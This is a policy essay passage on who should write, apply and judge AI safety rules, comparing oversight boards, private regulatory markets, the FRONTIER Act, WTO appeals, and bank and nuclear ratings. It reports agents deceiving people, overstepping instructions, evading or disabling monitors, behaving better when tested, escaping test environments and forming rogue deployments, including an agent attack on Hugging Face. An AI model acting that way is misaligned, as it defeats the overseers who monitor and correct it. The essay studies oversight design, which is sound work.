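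The 74% is less impressive than it looks, because "progress" can last a long time. The appendix to Meta's report on the second half of 2025 listed 6 policy recommendations as complete, 34 as in progress and 3 as long term. The list may omit recommendations that Meta finished earlier, so these numbers show how much remained open but not the rate of completion.

Meta's compliance with the Board's binding rulings is encouraging, but restoring a post costs the company almost nothing. A ruling that an AI developer had breached its monitoring rule could delay a profitable release, and we can't infer from the Board's record whether a developer would comply in that case. The Board's reach is also limited. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) presents the Board's first review of how the company disables accounts as a milestone, five years after the Board started work. *The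 Role of Quasi-Judicial Oversight* (Chu, 2026) credits the Board with influencing Meta's policies and increasing transparency, but finds it weakened by limited independence and narrow jurisdiction. A company that writes the charter can agree to obey every ruling and still keep the questions it cares about most outside the oversight body's jurisdiction.

### The safest power to hand over?

Of the powers beyond inspection, the power to apply rules is probably the easiest for a developer to accept. An assessor that applies the company's framework only holds the company to promises it chose to make, and the company can see in advance what it has to do. The assessor's mistakes are also easier to correct, because anyone with the framework and the evidence can check its reasoning, whereas there is much less to check in a judgement that the remaining risk is too high.

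Applying rules also requires less political authority. Kalkar and colleagues would limit private verifiers to predetermined requirements, partly to ease fears that the verifiers would pursue an ideology. Someone who distrusts METR's views on AI risk could still trust it to count sessions.

This power rewards developers who promise little. Suppose one company promises to monitor 99% of its agent sessions and manages 97%, while another promises 80% and manages 82%. An auditor would find the first company in breach and pass the second, although the first monitors a much larger share of its sessions. This gives the first company an incentive to promise less. Fines for breaking one's own framework, as in Illinois, strengthen that incentive.

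Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews could become box-ticking exercises if commitments are so vague that they allow almost any behaviour. Their examples include Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit" outside expert advice, which would be hard for the company to break. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework described its own risk thresholds as "speculative".

When a rule is so vague that an assessor can't tell what compliance would mean, the assessor can decline to give a pass. Homewood and colleagues suggest requiring reviewers to list the commitments that need clearer wording. They also want developers to replace optional clauses with if-then commitments that specify what triggers a consultation with experts. A stronger remedy is to interpret ambiguous rules against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts. Under this approach, OpenAI would have had good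 reason to write its autonomy condition into the framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. But a developer that expects to lose disputes over ambiguous wording may respond by writing clear but weak rules.

Interpretation can't strengthen a rule that is clear but weak. Legislators could set minimum requirements, but the Illinois Act mostly lists the subjects a framework must address and lets the developer choose how demanding its commitments are.

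## The power to elaborate and write rules

Suppose the assessor has ruled that sub-agents count as sessions, and the invented company now monitors all of them. Its framework still contains nothing about agents that run during training. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives copies of a model a huge number of practice tasks, often with tools such as a web browser, and rewards the attempts that succeed. Each attempt is one run of an agent on a task, so it fits the definition of a session. But the company wrote the 95% rule with its employees' agents in mind, and the rule gives absurd results for training.

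Suppose training produced 5 million practice attempts while the employees' agents and their sub-agents ran 120,000 sessions. The company's coverage would be 2.3% if it monitored all of the agents' sessions and none of the training, and 97.7% if it did the reverse. If the assessor doesn't count practice attempts as sessions, no rule covers training. If the assessor does count them, the rule is useless, so either way somebody has to write a new one.

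Real developers may have a similar gap. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI's monitoring ran across "standard internal deployments", which may not include training. OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its training after the Hugging Face attack.

Whoever writes a training rule would have to decide three things that the phrase "95% of agent sessions" does not settle: whether the monitor must watch every attempt or only a sample, how soon a person must respond to an alarm, and whether the company may reward the model for not setting off the monitor. Such a reward might teach the model to hide misbehaviour instead of avoiding it.

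### Why the rules run out

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, think such gaps are unavoidable. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they give two reasons why nobody can foresee what an AI system will do. Developers want systems that solve problems people can't, and it is hard to predict or check a system that reasons better than you do. The systems are also general, so their designers can't test them in every use. In addition, engineers change the technology faster than legislatures change the law.

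Even a rule's definition of the models it covers can become outdated. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) points out that many proposed thresholds for regulating models predate reasoning models, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning after the main training run. Those thresholds would have missed some models that were clearly at the frontier. Ball would therefore regulate companies instead of models, which would also bring internal models within the rules.

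Hadfield and Clark use "technical deficit" for the inability of legislatures and agencies to turn broad aims into technical requirements, and "democratic deficit" for private companies and committees making choices that belong to the public. The training rule could suffer from both. An engineer can estimate how many incidents a monitor would catch and how much it would slow training, but how much delay to accept for how much safety is a political choice.

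### Who could write the missing rule

At least four parties could do it:

| Author | Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Amends its framework | Knows its own training systems and can act within days | Can choose a rule it already meets |
| Assessor | Issues a reading that binds the company in later periods | Knows the facts and has less at stake than the developer | Has no public authority, and may go on to judge compliance with its own rule |
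| Standards body | Publishes a technical standard | Gives every company the same rule | Works by consensus, often with heavy industry influence |
| Legislature | Passes or amends a law | Answers to voters | Is slow and lacks technical detail |

Developers currently write their own rules. This is often harmless, because a company that discovers a gap may want to close it, but it also allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. Illinois will require developers to publish and justify material changes, but not to get anyone's approval. None of the published terms of the autumn's assessments lets an assessor issue a binding interpretation of the rules. American constitutional law also limits how much rule-making power a legislature can delegate to private bodies.

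Governments have relied heavily on standards bodies, but Hadfield and Clark object that these bodies are suited to uncontroversial technical questions. In 2021, the International Organization for Standardization published a technical report that sets out statistical measures of bias in AI, whereas elsewhere in the economy, judges, juries and specialised regulators decide what counts as discrimination, and they are ultimately accountable to the public. Industry influence is another problem. Hadfield and Clark cite research on American accounting standards in which industry groups supplied an average of 60 to 65% of the responses to draft rules.

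China's experience suggests that a standards body can be quick and precise when a government directs it. After China introduced rules for generative AI in 2023, its national standards organisation turned them into tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of a sample it should answer. Hadfield and Clark note that the effect of these requirements on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown. A model can also pass the test and still answer dangerous questions that the test doesn't include.

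### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark's own solution would give private bodies much more power than any AI assessor now has. They first released the idea in 2019, and Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, developed it into a proposal for AI governance in general. It works as follows:

1. The government decides what outcome it wants. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as no unjustified discrimination in hiring.
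2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which has to demonstrate that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires every developer to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator. Developers can choose among the regulators, and switch, on grounds of cost and efficiency.
4. The private regulator devises the detailed requirements and checks that its clients meet them. It may also penalise them. Its authority comes partly from its contract with the developer and partly from the government, which authorises it to collect fines or impose requirements.
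5. The government audits the results and can suspend, restrict or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

A private regulator in this scheme would hold most of an assessor's powers. In the monitoring case, the government might require that agents in training not access outside systems. One regulator might insist on a monitor for every practice attempt, while another might let its clients monitor a sample if they cut the training computers off from the internet. Both could define a session themselves, without needing a legislature to do it.

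The market is meant to attract investment. Hadfield and Clark argue that government engineers lack the incentives to invent new methods of oversight, and that AI companies invent such methods to serve corporate goals. If developers had to buy oversight, people who now build safety tools inside those companies could start their own firms. A regulator could also hold licences from several countries, so a developer could enter several markets by satisfying one regulator, while each government kept its own requirements.

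Hadfield and Clark apply their regulatory model to the danger that terrorists might use AI to make biological weapons. Developers would have to hire a licensed company to attack their AI models' safeguards. At first, the licensing condition would be a general principle, roughly that a company's tests warrant high confidence that the AI model does not help terrorists make such weapons. A government expert group would decide what "high confidence" means and would revise its interpretation as it learned from the licensed companies' work. Over time, metrics or more detailed conditions would be added to the principle.

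Hadfield and Clark acknowledge weaknesses in private regulation. A private regulator may help its clients cheat to keep their business, and two or three developers could hardly support several competing regulators. They also warn against weak public oversight, citing the credit rating agencies, which governments shielded from liability before the 2008 crisis, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed years of underfunded supervision by the American aviation regulator. Governments would still have to hire technical experts to judge the private regulators.

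The shortage of customers is especially serious at the frontier. Hadfield and Clark imagine a government supervising five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. Only six companies signed the White House accord, so five regulators would have about one customer each. The government would save almost no effort, and a regulator that lost one customer could lose its whole income.

Clark works at a company the scheme would regulate, and co-author Hadfield listed OpenAI among her affiliations in 2023. The proposal would require both companies to pay for outside regulation, so it isn't obviously self-serving, but it would also spare them detailed rules written by an agency.

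### Ball's voluntary version

Dean Ball, a policy researcher, names Hadfield and Clark's paper as one of his largest inspirations. He was a fellow at Fathom, the group that campaigns for licensed private verifiers, when he published his own version. In his scheme, developers join voluntarily and in return are protected from some lawsuits.

A government commission would license private bodies that are technically competent and independent of the industry. Each body would publish security and safety standards, certify developers that met them, and audit each developer once a year. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or loss) when somebody else misused its model. It would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body withdrew its certificate.

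| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Who sets the aim | Government, as a metric or principle | The law names the harms to prevent; lawmakers could add specific targets later |
| Who writes the detailed rules | Private regulator | Private body |
| Who checks compliance | Private regulator | Private body |
| Penalty for the developer | Fines or new requirements | Loss of certificate and legal protection |
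| Government's control | Licenses regulators according to results | Licenses bodies according to competence and independence, and revokes licences for negligence |

Ball wants the commission's powers to be "significant and narrow". It could investigate the private bodies that certify developers and cancel their licences, but he would not give it broad authority to make rules, because he fears political interference and a gradual expansion of its mission. If the commission cancelled a body's licence, every developer certified by that body would immediately lose protection. This would give developers a reason to avoid the most lenient body. But the penalty is so severe that the commission might hesitate to use it, particularly if most of the industry shared one certifier.

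Ball argues for the legal protection on the grounds that AI is a platform, like electricity or the telephone network, and nobody sues the phone company when a fraudster makes calls. He also argues that without a special scheme, judges and juries with no particular expertise would write the first real standards for AI while deciding odd cases. Ball offers a weaker version of the protection, in which full protection ends above a threshold such as $500 million of property damage. Above that threshold, courts would presume that the developer took reasonable care, but a victim could try to prove otherwise.

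The protection wouldn't cover the agents in the training case. Ball excludes harm from a developer's own use of its models, and his example is a model that escapes from its secure environment and injures third parties. A private body could still make monitoring during training a condition of its certificate. The company might comply to keep its protection against claims over customers' misuse, and the fear of lawsuits over an escape would give it another reason to do so.

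Ball presents voluntary participation as a market test between private governance and ordinary liability. The test would show which system is more popular with developers, but that is weak evidence about which one prevents more harm. His private bodies would also have more freedom than Hadfield and Clark's, because they would define the standard of care before any government had said what results it expected.

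### The WTO's Appellate Body

The history of the World Trade Organization (WTO) shows what can happen when a delegate fills gaps in the rules. In 1994, the WTO's founding members agreed that panels would decide trade disputes and that a permanent Appellate Body would review the panels' legal interpretations. Rulings could not "add to or diminish" the members' rights and obligations. Only the members could adopt official interpretations, by a three-quarters vote. On paper, then, the Appellate Body could apply the rules but not elaborate them.

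The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) came to believe that the Appellate Body had ignored this division. In its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), USTR accused the Appellate Body of filling "gaps" in the agreements with obligations that governments had never accepted. It also objected that the body gave advisory opinions on questions that didn't need an answer, repeatedly missed a 90-day deadline, and treated old rulings as binding precedent. USTR's underlying objection was about legitimacy. It said that the United States could not submit to a rule imposed by "three individuals sitting in Geneva" without the agreement of its government or Congress.

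One of the fiercest arguments was over zeroing, a method of calculating dumping. Dumping means exporting a product for less than its normal price, usually the price at home. Suppose a foreign firm charges $100 at home and sends two equal shipments to the United States, one priced at $90 a unit and the other at $110. If officials average the two, they find no dumping. If they use zeroing, they count the $10 shortfall on the first shipment but treat the $10 excess on the second as zero, so they find dumping and can impose a duty. The Appellate Body held that the rules prohibited zeroing. USTR replied that the text contained no such prohibition and expressly allowed for more than one permissible interpretation.

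A WTO case about clove cigarettes shows how easily interpretation becomes rule-writing. WTO members must leave a "reasonable interval" between publishing a technical regulation and enforcing it. The Appellate Body read this as at least six months, relying on a 2001 decision that all members had adopted, though not through the official procedure for interpretations. Hart and Murrill (2021), in *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, a study for the US Congress, explain that general treaty law lets judges consider later agreements of this kind. The United States had accepted in the case that the decision was potentially relevant.

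Hart and Murrill set out other defences. Negotiators sometimes leave a treaty vague on purpose because they can't agree on anything clearer, and judges must still decide the resulting disputes. The parties had often asked for the rulings that USTR complained about. In a dispute about aircraft subsidies, for example, the United States offered its own answer to a procedural question on appeal and only later objected to the Appellate Body answering it. On precedent, the Appellate Body had said in 2008 that panels should decide the same legal question in the same way unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. Some commentators take this to mean only that earlier reasoning is persuasive.

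*Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (2020) was blunter, calling USTR's work "sophomoric" and pointing out that the United States had lost more WTO cases than any other country. That record is a reason to suspect USTR's motives, but it doesn't settle whether the Appellate Body exceeded its mandate. According to Hart and Murrill, some other members shared some of the American concerns.

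The United States won the argument in practice by blocking appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. The Obama administration opposed individual candidates, and the Trump administration then blocked all appointments as terms expired. On 11 December 2019, the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needed to hear appeals. A losing government can now leave the ruling against it unresolved by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The WTO's director-general calls this appealing "into the void" in The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026).

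On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) records that this was the 102nd such proposal and that the United States again refused, having listed 56 examples of overreach the month before. According to WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, 61 members have joined an interim arrangement to handle appeals instead, which has resolved two so far. Governments still bring new disputes and settle many of them.

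Alter argued that judges are safer when several governments must agree before punishing a court. But the requirement for agreement made the Appellate Body more vulnerable, because one government could disable it by withholding consent to new members.

The case also suggests that the power to apply rules can grow into a power to write them if nobody can easily correct the results. To override the Appellate Body's reading with an official interpretation, the WTO would have needed the votes of 123 of its 164 members in 2021. Testimony before the Senate Finance Committee (2020) linked the strength of dispute settlement to a lack of balance in the organisation, and quoted the US trade representative's complaint that governments sued for concessions they could never have negotiated. A frontier developer can replace its own rule, but if it could never reverse an assessor's reading of the training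 gap, it would soon have the same complaint. This is another reason to let a regulator overturn such readings.

### Do assessors know enough?

Both proposals for private rule-making assume that private specialists know more than public agencies. Ball expects the knowledge gap between a developer and a specialised private body to be smaller than the gap between a developer and a government. This is plausible for agents in training. METR's staff at OpenAI are examining misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and few officials have comparable experience.

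But METR has that knowledge largely because OpenAI gave it access. An agency with a legal right to the same access, and enough money to hire some of the same people, could acquire it too. State institutes already know more where the evidence is classified. Finding faults is also a different skill from writing rules. An investigator may know how one company's agents evaded a monitor and still write a rule that makes no sense for another company's training system. Assessors' greater knowledge is a reason to ask them to draft technical rules, but it gives them no special claim to decide how much delay or risk the public should accept.

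### Can a government specify the outcome?

Regulatory markets depend on the government being able to tell whether a private regulator is succeeding. The government could realistically do this for self-driving cars, because accidents are common enough to count, but catastrophes at frontier developers will hopefully be too rare to measure a regulator's success.

Suppose a government wants the chance of a catastrophe at each developer to stay below 1% per year, and six developers then operate for five years without one. If the true chance were 5% per year and the years were independent, there would still be about a 21% chance of no catastrophe in those 30 developer-years (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). A government that relied on whether a catastrophe had occurred could therefore easily renew a bad regulator's licence, and might have no clear evidence against the regulator until a catastrophe happened.

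The government could instead count near misses, such as agents escaping from test environments. Several occurred in the summer of 2026. However, a developer that monitors its training will discover more escapes than one that doesn't, so a simple count would penalise the better regulator. To make the numbers comparable, the government would have to specify how closely developers must monitor, which would mean writing a rule it had meant to delegate.

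Hadfield and Clark's example about biological weapons avoids this problem by starting with a principle and an expert group. Somebody in the group still has to decide what "high confidence" requires. One advantage is that the people making that decision would answer to the public. But the government would need much of the expertise that it delegated for lack of, so private rule-writing will probably reduce the state's work less than its supporters hope.

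### Judging compliance with your own rule

In both schemes, the body that writes the detailed rules also checks whether developers follow them. This is practical because the body that wrote a rule knows what it was for and learns from each inspection where it fails. If METR wrote the training rule and then discovered that agents could switch off the monitor, it could correct the wording within days, while a separate standards committee might take months.

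An assessor that writes a rule also stakes its reputation on it. Suppose METR requires monitoring of a random 10% of practice attempts, the company complies, and an agent escapes during an unmonitored attempt. People could blame either the rule or the company, so METR would have a reason to find a breach, perhaps by reading a stricter duty into the rule afterwards. Before an accident, it might be tempted to overlook evidence that 10% was too low. An assessor could also write requirements that create work for itself, even if it believed they were necessary.

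Kalkar and colleagues would prevent this by keeping those who set rules from applying them. The WTO's experience suggests this separation can't be complete, since any body that decides hard cases will settle some questions the drafters left open. But a separate body could still decide the larger additions. The assessor that discovers the training gap could publish a draft rule, a regulator could adopt or amend it, and the rule could apply only to later training runs. A different assessor could then check compliance. The field has only a few dozen organisations, so developers and governments couldn't do this for every clarification, but they could probably do so for a rule that covers 5 million practice attempts.

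## The power to judge whether safety is adequate

Suppose the invented company has fixed its coverage problem. It now monitors all 120,000 sessions that its employees' agents and their sub-agents run, so an auditor applying the 95% rule would pass it. The assessor then stages 200 acts of misbehaviour, such as an agent copying a password it has no use for, and the monitors catch only 140 of them. The company's framework commits it to running monitors but sets no minimum for how much they must catch, so the company has broken no rule. The assessor may still think that a company whose monitors miss 30% of misbehaviour shouldn't give its agents access to its security systems. An assessor with the power to judge adequacy could rule that the remaining risk is too high.

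### An estimate and a choice

This ruling combines an estimate of the risk with a choice about how much risk to bear.

Suppose an agent seriously misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions. There would then be 12 such acts in the period, and the monitors would miss 3.6 of them on average. If one missed act in 100 leads to a disaster, the chance of a disaster in the period is about 3.6%.

The assessor measured the miss rate, but it had to guess how often agents misbehave and how often a missed act ends badly. The chance of a disaster is about 0.4% if agents misbehave a tenth as often as it guessed, and about 30% if they misbehave ten times as often. The measured miss rate may also be too low, because an agent trying to hide may evade the monitors more often than a staged imitation does. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to use test results to learn much about behaviour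 outside the settings tested. Evaluators also worry that models notice when they are being tested and behave better, which would make misbehaviour look rarer than it is.

Now suppose better monitors would cut the miss rate to 10% and the chance of a disaster to 1.2%, but delay the company's next model by two months. Deciding whether the delay is worth it requires a value judgement as well as arithmetic, because it means weighing different people's interests. Customers would wait longer for a useful product and the company would lose revenue, while much of the benefit would go to people who have never dealt with the company.

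### Should experts only estimate?

A natural conclusion is that an unelected assessor should estimate the risk and leave the choice to someone with public authority. Kalkar and colleagues reflect this view in their principle that findings are evidence and not verdicts. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, also wants embedded outsiders to inform the government and to have little authority beyond what it asks of them. The government would then decide on each intervention separately. He concedes that this leaves a lot to the executive branch, which is a drawback if you distrust the administration.

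Estimates contain value judgements too, which is a problem for this division of labour. An assessor reporting a single number must choose among 0.4%, 3.6% and 30%, and a reasonable choice depends partly on whether a false alarm would be worse than a missed disaster. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk. Reporting the whole range helps, but the assessor still decides which scenarios are plausible enough to include and which harms to count.

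The standard of proof matters as well. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, in a risk report, that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automating research and development. METR found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It is a policy decision whether a developer may proceed once an evaluator agrees that the risk is very low, or only once the developer has shown this itself.

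The democratic argument for leaving the judgement with developers is also weaker than it seems. Nobody elected them either, and they gain much more than an assessor does from a lenient answer. The argument instead supports having a legislature or public agency decide how much risk is tolerable. Until one does, an assessor that publishes its own view of whether safety is adequate at least gives the public something to compare with the company's.

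A legislature that set a limit on risk would also have to set a standard of proof. If the law only required the chance of a disaster to stay below 1%, the company could cite the estimate of 0.4% and the assessor could cite 30%.

### The European Code: the developer decides

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Code's chapter on safety and security. Under Commitment 4, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a developer that signs the Code specifies its own criteria for accepting "systemic" risks, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. The developer then determines whether its model's risks are acceptable and decides on that basis whether to continue developing, selling or using the model.

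Outsiders supply evidence for this decision. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes a requirement that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators", as well as the developer's own staff, test the model. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exemption could matter because the field is so small. The Act itself recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, according to NPR, so the duty binds only developers that sign the Code.

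The European AI Office reviews the developer's reasoning. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, explains that signatories to the code must give the Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market. The Office is part of the European Commission, which can impose fines and issue orders.

In the monitoring case, the evaluator would report that the monitors miss 30% of staged misbehaviour, and the company could reply that its criteria allow this. The Office would then have to decide whether to object. Reports from several developers would help it decide, because it could ask why one company tolerates ten times as much risk as another. But the company sets the criteria first, and the evaluator has no formal say in them.

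### The FRONTIER Act: a licensed assessor decides

An American bill would give the assessor much more say over whether safety is adequate. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in July. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) page still listed it as pending in committee. Leicht thinks its language would be a good basis for a law but doubts that Congress will act in time.

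The bill separates the two questions about rules and adequacy more clearly than any law or contract discussed so far:

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who undergoes it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
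| Who does it | A competent third party | An IVO that the Commerce Department has licensed |
| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with its own framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |

The largest developers would undergo both the audit and the assessment. A company with full coverage but weak monitors would pass the audit but could fail the assessment. Within 14 days of receiving the IVO's report, the company would have to describe how it was carrying out the recommended corrections. Within another week, the IVO would state whether those actions were enough, and the company would send that opinion to the Commerce Department. The IVO would also have to report within seven days if it concluded that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

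Under the bill, a level of mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The campaign group Fathom praises the bill for holding both developers and their verifiers to one public standard. On paper, then, the IVO applies Congress's value judgement rather than making its own.

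In practice, much of the value judgement would still fall to the IVO. Suppose the work of the company's agents is worth $400 million over the period and a disaster would cost $5 billion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the chance of disaster is 3.6% (an expected loss of $180 million) but not if it is 30% ($1.5 billion), so the result depends on the IVO's guess about how often agents misbehave. The IVO would also have to put a value on the benefits, which evaluators have no special expertise in doing, and it would probably get most of its figures from the developer.

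The definition is also oddly lenient towards risks that are cheap to reduce. If better monitors cost $20 million and cut the chance of disaster from 3.6% to 1.2%, they would reduce expected losses by $120 million and easily pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But the company already meets the bill's definition without them, and the IVO's recommendations are supposed to cover what is necessary to reach an acceptable level of risk. The definition also gives a dollar of profit for the developer the same weight as a dollar of loss for a stranger.

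The IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to implement. This gives it a reason to recommend too much rather than too little. But the developer selects the IVO and would presumably prefer one that recommends less, so the IVO also has a reason to recommend too little.

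A developer that disagreed with an IVO's judgement would still have some room to resist, because the IVO couldn't enforce it. The bill's section on IVOs penalises a company for not filing its response, but doesn't explicitly require the company to carry out the IVO's recommendations. The Commerce Department's regulations could make some corrections mandatory, however. If the IVO thinks the danger is imminent, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary decides whether to intervene.

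### Bank examiners' ratings

Bank examiners have made judgements of this kind for decades. In the United States, they grade a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, then give it an overall rating. The system is known as CAMELS, after the initials. A bank can meet every numerical requirement and still get a poor grade for its management. The ratings are confidential, partly because publishing a bad one could start a run on the bank.

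Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026), two professors at the Wharton School, argued in the Wall Street Journal that the government should oversee AI developers as it oversees banks. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile blog post by A Plebe's Site, quotes some of their reasons. Banks are "too complex to govern through legislated rules alone" and change too fast for one-time approval, and they show supervisors information that they could never safely publish. The same is true of frontier developers. The proposed AI supervisor would be a public body funded by industry fees. The Senate would confirm its leaders, the president could remove them, and its expert staff would be insulated from daily politics. The argument therefore supports letting public officials judge whether safety is adequate, but it lends little support to giving private assessors the same power.

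Conti-Brown gives a reason for this in a law review article on bank supervision. Bankers manage risk from day to day, but public officials can't give up control of the risk that remains, because the government has in effect guaranteed the resilience of the financial system. A similar argument applies to AI. No government has guaranteed the industry, but the public would bear any losses from an AI disaster that exceeded what the developer was worth.

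The record of bank supervision is mixed. Three of the four largest bank failures in American history by nominal assets happened in the spring of 2023, at Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank. Tarullo (2026), in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, recalls that people who disagreed about whether the capital and liquidity rules had been too weak largely agreed that supervision was at fault. A Plebe's Site goes further and takes the failures as proof that experts inside a bank can't be trusted to notice even basic errors.

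The Federal Reserve's own April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank supports a narrower criticism, that examiners saw much of what was wrong but were slow to downgrade the bank and slower to make it act. They noticed weaknesses in how it managed interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed first, with 31 supervisory findings still open.

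Grades also go out of date. Cole and Gunther, in *Predicting Bank Failures* (1998), found that a statistical model using a bank's published accounts usually predicted failure better than a rating more than two quarters old. An AI developer can replace its agents and monitors within six months, so an IVO that reported only as often as the FRONTIER Act requires could easily be grading systems that no longer exist. The duty to issue extra reports when circumstances change may therefore matter more than the regular schedule.

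### Nuclear plant ratings

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private body, which makes it a closer precedent for AI assessors. American utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities spends a couple of weeks at a plant, watches people work, and judges the plant against standards of excellence that go beyond the government's rules. INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but makes sure the heads of the other utilities know which utilities are doing badly.

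Unplanned shutdowns and serious incidents at American plants fell steeply in the two decades after INPO's founding. INPO probably deserves some credit. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules in those years, and plants earn more when they run without interruption, so the trend can't show how much the ratings contributed.

Two well-known failures show their limits. INPO had rightly criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but it couldn't make the utility act. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO misjudged the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a football-sized hole into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the government's inspectors had caught the problem in the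 years it took to develop.

INPO would be hard to copy in the AI industry. Nuclear utilities mostly didn't compete with one another, and each knew that an accident at any plant could shut down its own, so they had good reasons to share staff and put pressure on the worst performer. A serious AI accident could harm the whole AI industry too, but OpenAI would be very unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers watch its staff for two weeks. INPO's evaluators also knew from long experience what a well-run plant looked like, whereas nobody has comparable experience of running large numbers of AI agents safely.

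### What METR could conclude in May 2026

The best available indication of how far an assessor can get today is the Frontier Risk Report that METR published on 19 May 2026, after its pilot with four companies. It covers the companies' internal agents as they were in February and March. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, summarises the conclusions:

- Agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission.
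- They couldn't have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company made a high priority of shutting it down.
- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

METR reached these conclusions by asking what agents could do, what they would try to do, and whether safeguards would stop them. Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the job or appear to. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

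The evidence on monitoring shows why a miss rate is hard to interpret. METR's employee inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving model, disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors would have caught the employee almost immediately if they had also read the notes and brainstorming behind the attack. Models at the time had to reason in text to solve hard problems, so METR concluded that fooling the monitors would be very hard for them. The same test could therefore have supported an alarming conclusion or a reassuring one, depending on whether models had to reason in text, which later models may not need to do.

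These are fairly careful estimates of risk. But METR gave no probability of catastrophe, and its published conclusions don't include a ruling that the remaining risk was acceptable. An official deciding whether to let the companies continue would have learned that a small rogue deployment was possible and a large, lasting one was not, but would still have had to judge whether that was safe enough.

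Anyone who had concluded from METR's report in May that safety was adequate would also have had to reconsider within two months, because about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July. The attack doesn't refute the report, since METR had only ruled out that a large rogue deployment could stay hidden from an active investigation, and had warned that the situation would get worse.

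### How outsiders scored the safety frameworks

An assessor could also judge adequacy by comparing a developer's framework with good practice elsewhere. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) did this for twelve companies, scoring each framework on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the field can't fully explain the low scores.

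The scores are easy to overinterpret. All the raters worked at SaferAI when they did the study, and they based their criteria on an earlier framework by Siméon Campos, one of the raters, and others. They acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement, that they checked whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that a company's conduct may differ from its documents. A company with excellent monitors would score badly if it had few commitments in its framework. The invented company might score well for its coverage rule, although its monitors miss 30% of misbehaviour.

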